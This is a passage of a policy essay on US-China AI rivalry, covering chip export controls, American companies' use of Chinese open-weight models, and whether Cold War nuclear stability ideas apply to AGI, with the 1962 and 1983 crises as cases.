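Brands told Pethokoukis that the idea of keeping China hooked on American chips was "sort of laughable" given the past 15 years of Chinese industrial policy. His argument is the stronger one. Beijing was trying to replace foreign chips long before the 2022 controls, and when Washington offered the H200, Beijing rationed it, which a government content to depend on Nvidia would not have done.

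His reply does not address the point about customers, however. Beijing always wanted a domestic chip industry, but the controls gave that industry buyers it had struggled to win. James reports that Chinese-made chips had cornered the home market by August 2026, as the critics predicted, though a large share of the market may still be a small number of chips if supply is short. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* cites testimony that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. In 2024, China had legally imported about a million downgraded Nvidia chips and smuggled in others. Those figures are more than a year old, but they suggest that the controls caused a shortage, at least for a time.

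Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chip controls alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) similarly concludes that the controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. Neither paper responds to Brands, who claims only that the controls slow China down. Chinese models came within months of American ones while the controls were in force, so any delay has been modest or has mostly affected something other than model quality, such as how many users Chinese companies can serve.

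Whether a modest delay is worth its drawbacks depends partly on how soon much more powerful AI arrives. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that controls have to balance the advantage they protect against harm to other interests, including America's share of the world market. Even a few months could matter if a decisive breakthrough is near, but market share counts for more in a contest that lasts decades. This is awkward for Brands, who expects a long competition in which adoption matters as much as invention. His best answer is that chips that improve Chinese military capabilities, such as drones and cyberattacks, are dangerous on any timeline. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, likewise warns that Washington may be trading long-term advantage for short-term calm.

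### A rival that trades with everyone

Countries stand to lose much more trade by joining a coalition against China than they did by joining one against the Soviet Union. China accounts for roughly a seventh of the world's goods exports. The Soviet share in the 1980s was around 4 percent, and more than half of Soviet trade was with other communist countries. CoCom therefore asked Western companies to give up a minor market, whereas ASML made more than a third of its sales in China in 2024.

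China can also retaliate in ways the Soviet Union could not. Bresnick attributes the Trump administration's softer technology policy to alarm over Chinese controls on rare earths, which many electronics and weapons require. Brands proposes building supply chains with allies, and the minerals agreements are a start. But until the new mines and refineries are running, Beijing can use its rare earth controls to retaliate against American chip controls, and allies with less leverage will be even more exposed.

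American companies are also adopting Chinese AI. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). It focuses on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The chairmen found that such models spread because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open-weight model competes at the same price and performance. They also acknowledged that much of the use is hard to track, so the extent of the dependence is unknown.

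The chairmen compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. The comparison is imperfect, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, and can often replace it without removing any hardware. But the chairmen say that companies adapt and rename the models until their origin is hard to trace, and that replacing them can take months. They also report that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, which would leave foreign users with aging versions.

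Their findings also show a gap in technology denial, because chip controls do not stop Chinese developers from training their systems on the outputs of American models. The chairmen attribute much of China's apparent progress to developers who used fraudulent accounts to collect those outputs. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, is on a Commerce Department list that restricts what American companies can sell it. Even so, an American AI company reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

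CoCom never had to deal with Western companies choosing Soviet computers that were cheaper than Western ones and nearly as good. The chairmen want Washington to support an American open-weight alternative, keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and work with allies on common rules. Allies will have little reason to accept such rules while they can see American companies saving money with Chinese models.

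## Whether Cold War ideas of stability apply to AGI

Brands wants the United States to keep its lead in AI partly because he thinks this would help preserve peace as AGI approaches. The best-known Cold War theory of peace, by contrast, holds that the superpowers avoided war because neither could escape destruction, no matter which was ahead.

### How nuclear stability was supposed to work

Strategic stability means that neither rival has a strong reason to strike first or to race for a decisive edge. American strategists came to think it depended on mutual vulnerability, meaning that each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. A government that expects devastating retaliation gains nothing by striking first, even if it fears its rival.

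Nuclear deterrence works only if enough weapons survive the first strike. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of them. The remaining 100 could still wreck the attacker's largest cities, so the country can wait when its radar shows a possible attack. If the attack would destroy all 1,000, the country has to fire at the first warning or lose them all. Both superpowers therefore put missiles in hardened silos and on submarines. In the mid-1960s Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, wanted enough surviving weapons to kill about a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy at least half of Soviet industry.

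Arms control protected this balance. A 1972 treaty limited missile defenses, because a country might risk attacking first if it could shoot down the missiles its enemy had left. A second agreement that year froze the number of missile launchers, which each side could count with its own satellites. In 1988, the superpowers also began inspecting each other's missile bases under a treaty they had signed the year before.

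In practice, neither side fully accepted the theory that mutual vulnerability prevents war. The United States kept aiming at Soviet nuclear forces and tracking Soviet submarines, while the Soviet Union kept building large, accurate missiles through the 1970s. Mutual vulnerability therefore can't fully explain the absence of war, and Brands can argue that American strength mattered too.

### Brands's case for advantage

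Brands's "Seeking Stability in the Age of AGI," the closing chapter of *Geopolitics of AI* (Johns Hopkins University Press, July 2026), makes two central claims, both quoted by Alnajar: that stability concepts inherited from the Cold War "conceal strategic traps," and that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage."

*The Twilight Struggle* describes the mistake of assuming that a rival shares American views of nuclear weapons. The United States might make a similar mistake with AI. If Washington held back for the sake of balance and Beijing did not think in those terms, American restraint would help China catch up.

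Some history supports the claim about advantage. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union until the late 1960s, and the Soviets never attacked it or its main allies. A country that is well ahead can also be patient, because it does not expect to lose by waiting. But strategic stability depends on both rivals, and American advantage reassures only the United States. Alnajar points out that the volume has no Chinese, Indian or Global South contributors, so nobody in it explains how China would see an American lead.

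Alnajar writes that the argument also loses its basis if the lead cannot be held. Leonard's prediction that AI will become a commodity casts doubt on whether it can. According to Alnajar, Brands's introduction presents Leonard's chapter only as a scenario in which alliances break apart and omits this prediction. Brands also concedes that rivals eventually overtake first movers, which raises the same doubt.

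Brands could answer that the United States needs to stay ahead only through the most dangerous years. That answer would be consistent, and the nuclear case offers some support, since the superpowers had set up a hotline and begun arms control talks by the time the Soviet Union caught up. He would then have to say how long those years will last. Current estimates put the American lead in AI at a few months, while its nuclear lead lasted about two decades.

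### The crises of 1962 and 1983

Brands is wary of judging whether people will lose control of AI, but he is more confident in criticizing scenarios in which AGI and autonomous weapons turn a crisis into runaway escalation. He told Pethokoukis that these scenarios often rest on "a faulty reading of the history of the Cold War."

Brands did not say which episodes he had in mind. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 partly supports him. President Kennedy and his advisers deliberated in secret for almost a week after discovering Soviet missiles in Cuba, then chose a naval blockade over an air strike. Nikita Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Both leaders grew more cautious as war came closer, rather than escalating uncontrollably.

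But they did not control everything. American destroyers dropped small charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

The crisis also casts doubt on the idea that American advantage keeps the peace. The United States had about eight times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, and American officials had announced a year earlier that they were far ahead. Historians think Khrushchev sent the missiles partly to protect Cuba and partly to narrow this gap. American strength may have helped persuade him to back down, but it had also given him a reason to take the risk. Twenty years later, several of Kennedy's advisers wrote that nuclear superiority had not been critical to the outcome and that American conventional forces near Cuba had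 mattered more.

The alarms of 1983 came during the Reagan buildup, which Brands credits with helping to end the Cold War. On September 26 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. In November, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft on alert. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders expected an attack.

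Brands is right that neither 1962 nor 1983 shows leaders sliding helplessly into war. Still, Arkhipov and Petrov mattered because each had the time and authority to doubt what he was seeing. If governments hand such decisions to AI systems, or let AI shorten the time for making them, they will remove a safeguard that worked in both cases. But they could keep people in those positions, so the Cold War does not show that AI must make escalation more likely.

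### Two rivals, one close to AGI

Suppose the United States is three months from AGI and China is nine months away. Leaders in both countries think AGI could greatly improve cyberattacks and military planning.

If Brands is right, the American lead should keep China cautious. Chinese leaders would see that an attack on American data centers risked a war with a stronger country, so they would wait or bargain. The United States would reach AGI first and use the six months before China caught up to strengthen its defenses.

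Someone who reasons from mutual vulnerability would expect a more dangerous three months. Chinese leaders might believe that AGI would let the United States cripple their nuclear forces, and that they had little time to act. They could hack the American project, sabotage its power supply or threaten a missile strike. To prevent this, the United States would have to slow down or convince Chinese leaders that they could still retaliate.

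| What has to be true | If American advantage keeps the peace | If mutual vulnerability keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | China learns of the breakthrough too late to stop it, or is afraid to try | Each side can tell roughly how close the other is |
| Speed | The United States turns AGI into usable power within six months | Progress is slow enough to leave time for threats and talks |
| Durability of the lead | The United States stays ahead after China reaches AGI | No lead, however brief, lets one side disarm the other |

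Brands's theory works best if the American lead is large enough to discourage attack but not large enough to threaten the Chinese government's survival. A smaller lead would give China little reason to hold back, and one large enough to disarm China would give it a strong reason to act before the three months are up. American nuclear superiority in the 1950s was roughly in the middle range, but nobody knows whether the United States could keep its AGI lead there, or whether Beijing would believe that it had.

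AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang have proposed using the threat of sabotage to create stability, an idea they call mutual assured AI malfunction. As TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* explains, a country that expects rivals to sabotage any bid for AI supremacy may decide not to make one. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, describe the idea as an analogue of mutual assured destruction. The resemblance is weaker than the name suggests, because nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, while sabotage has to come before AGI exists and rely on intelligence that may be wrong. The victim may also be able to repair the damage in weeks.

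Intelligence about rival AI programs is likely to be poor when it matters most. Whether a missile silo exists is a clear-cut question, but officials may disagree about whether a model counts as AGI even after testing it themselves.

Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution draws on experiments and wargames, including her own, in her chapter of *Geopolitics of AI*. She concludes that "fear is far less likely to lead to preemption than anger or overconfidence," as Alnajar quotes it. In one game, which she published with two colleagues in 2023, 580 players formed teams that acted as a country's leaders in a crisis between nuclear powers. The researchers varied whether a team could hack the enemy's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable. Vulnerable teams did not rush to use nuclear weapons, but some wanted to automate their nuclear forces or let commanders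 fire without further orders. Teams that could hack the enemy became more aggressive toward its nuclear forces.

This result partly supports Brands's argument, because it suggests that China might not lash out during the three months. It also suggests that the United States could be the greater danger once it had AGI and felt sure of it. But the game was about hacking and its players risked nothing, so the result is only a rough guide to how governments would respond to AGI.

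### Whether AGI could disarm a nuclear power

Much of this depends on whether AGI could end mutual vulnerability. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, which criticizes racing in general rather than Brands, takes the possibility seriously. It argues that if superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, as supporters of a race claim, China would rationally treat an American project as a threat to its existence. The essay suggests that superhuman cyberattacks might neutralize nuclear deterrents, and calls the resulting danger of war part of a "Manhattan Trap."

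Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* gives practical reasons to doubt that AGI could leave an enemy defenseless. Operators can disconnect critical systems from outside networks, and armies can survive heavy firepower by dispersing and hiding. AGI might therefore fight a cyberwar better than anyone does now and still leave the enemy able to defend itself.

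The essay goes too far in saying that AGI has no reliable way around that kind of isolation. In 2008 an infected USB drive carried malicious software into the US military's classified networks. But to disarm a nuclear power, an attacker must disable nearly every submarine, silo and mobile launcher at about the same time, and be confident beforehand that it will succeed. The skeptics have the better case for the first years of AGI, when the attacker would have had little chance to test such a plan.

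If they are right, an American lead is less frightening, and China has less reason to sabotage an American project. The lead is also less useful as a basis for peace, because nuclear retaliation would still restrain both countries. But Chinese leaders could still believe the more alarming forecasts, some of which come from American AI companies. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence fails in a winner-takes-all race because governments would consider a loss of sovereignty worse than mutual destruction. That argument holds only if governments believe the winner would take everything.

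### Restraint and resilience

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), two researchers at RAND, draw a different lesson from the nuclear rivalry. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they argue that expecting an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is itself a security risk for the United States, because it drives an all-out race. They want to make the AI ecosystem more resilient, which would deter attacks while American development continued. A country that can withstand a rival's breakthrough has less need to prevent it by force. The strategy's name recalls the nuclear strategists' term for absorbing a first strike before responding.

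In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, who also wrote a chapter for Brands's volume, favors a mixture of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. He is concerned with the situation in the worked case, in which one country thinks the other is about to reach superintelligence.

Neither proposal is a response to Brands, and a country could pursue resilience while trying to stay ahead. If China reached AGI first, resilience would still protect the United States, but the lead that Brands relies on would be gone. The weakness of resilience is that nobody knows exactly what a country would have to withstand. Cold War engineers could calculate how much concrete a silo needed, but no one can yet calculate what it would take to withstand an attack by AGI.

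Restraint raises the old problem of verification. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* notes that arms control has relied on tests, quantities or use that outsiders could see, and that AGI would be information technology whose use they cannot see. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that governments can count and cap. It also claims that China favors AI arms control because China is behind and intends to cheat.

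The Soviet record gives some reason for suspicion. Moscow ran a huge secret biological weapons program after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. But it mostly kept to the limits on missile launchers, which satellites could count. This suggests that the success of an agreement depends less on China's intentions than on whether the United States could catch it cheating. Governments cannot count algorithms, and a model is easy to copy. Large data centers and advanced chips are easier to find, so limits on those would be more like the limits on launchers.

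Brands is open to a conditional slowdown. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that by mid-September 2026, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Trump and Xi. Two days later, AEI published Brands's column on slowing down in step with China. A mutual slowdown fits his belief in advantage because the gap between the two countries would remain.

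China has an obvious reason to refuse such a bargain. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal. The limits on missile launchers came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had nearly caught up. In the 1940s, when only the United States had the bomb, Moscow rejected an American plan for international control that would have let the United States keep its weapons until inspections were in place.
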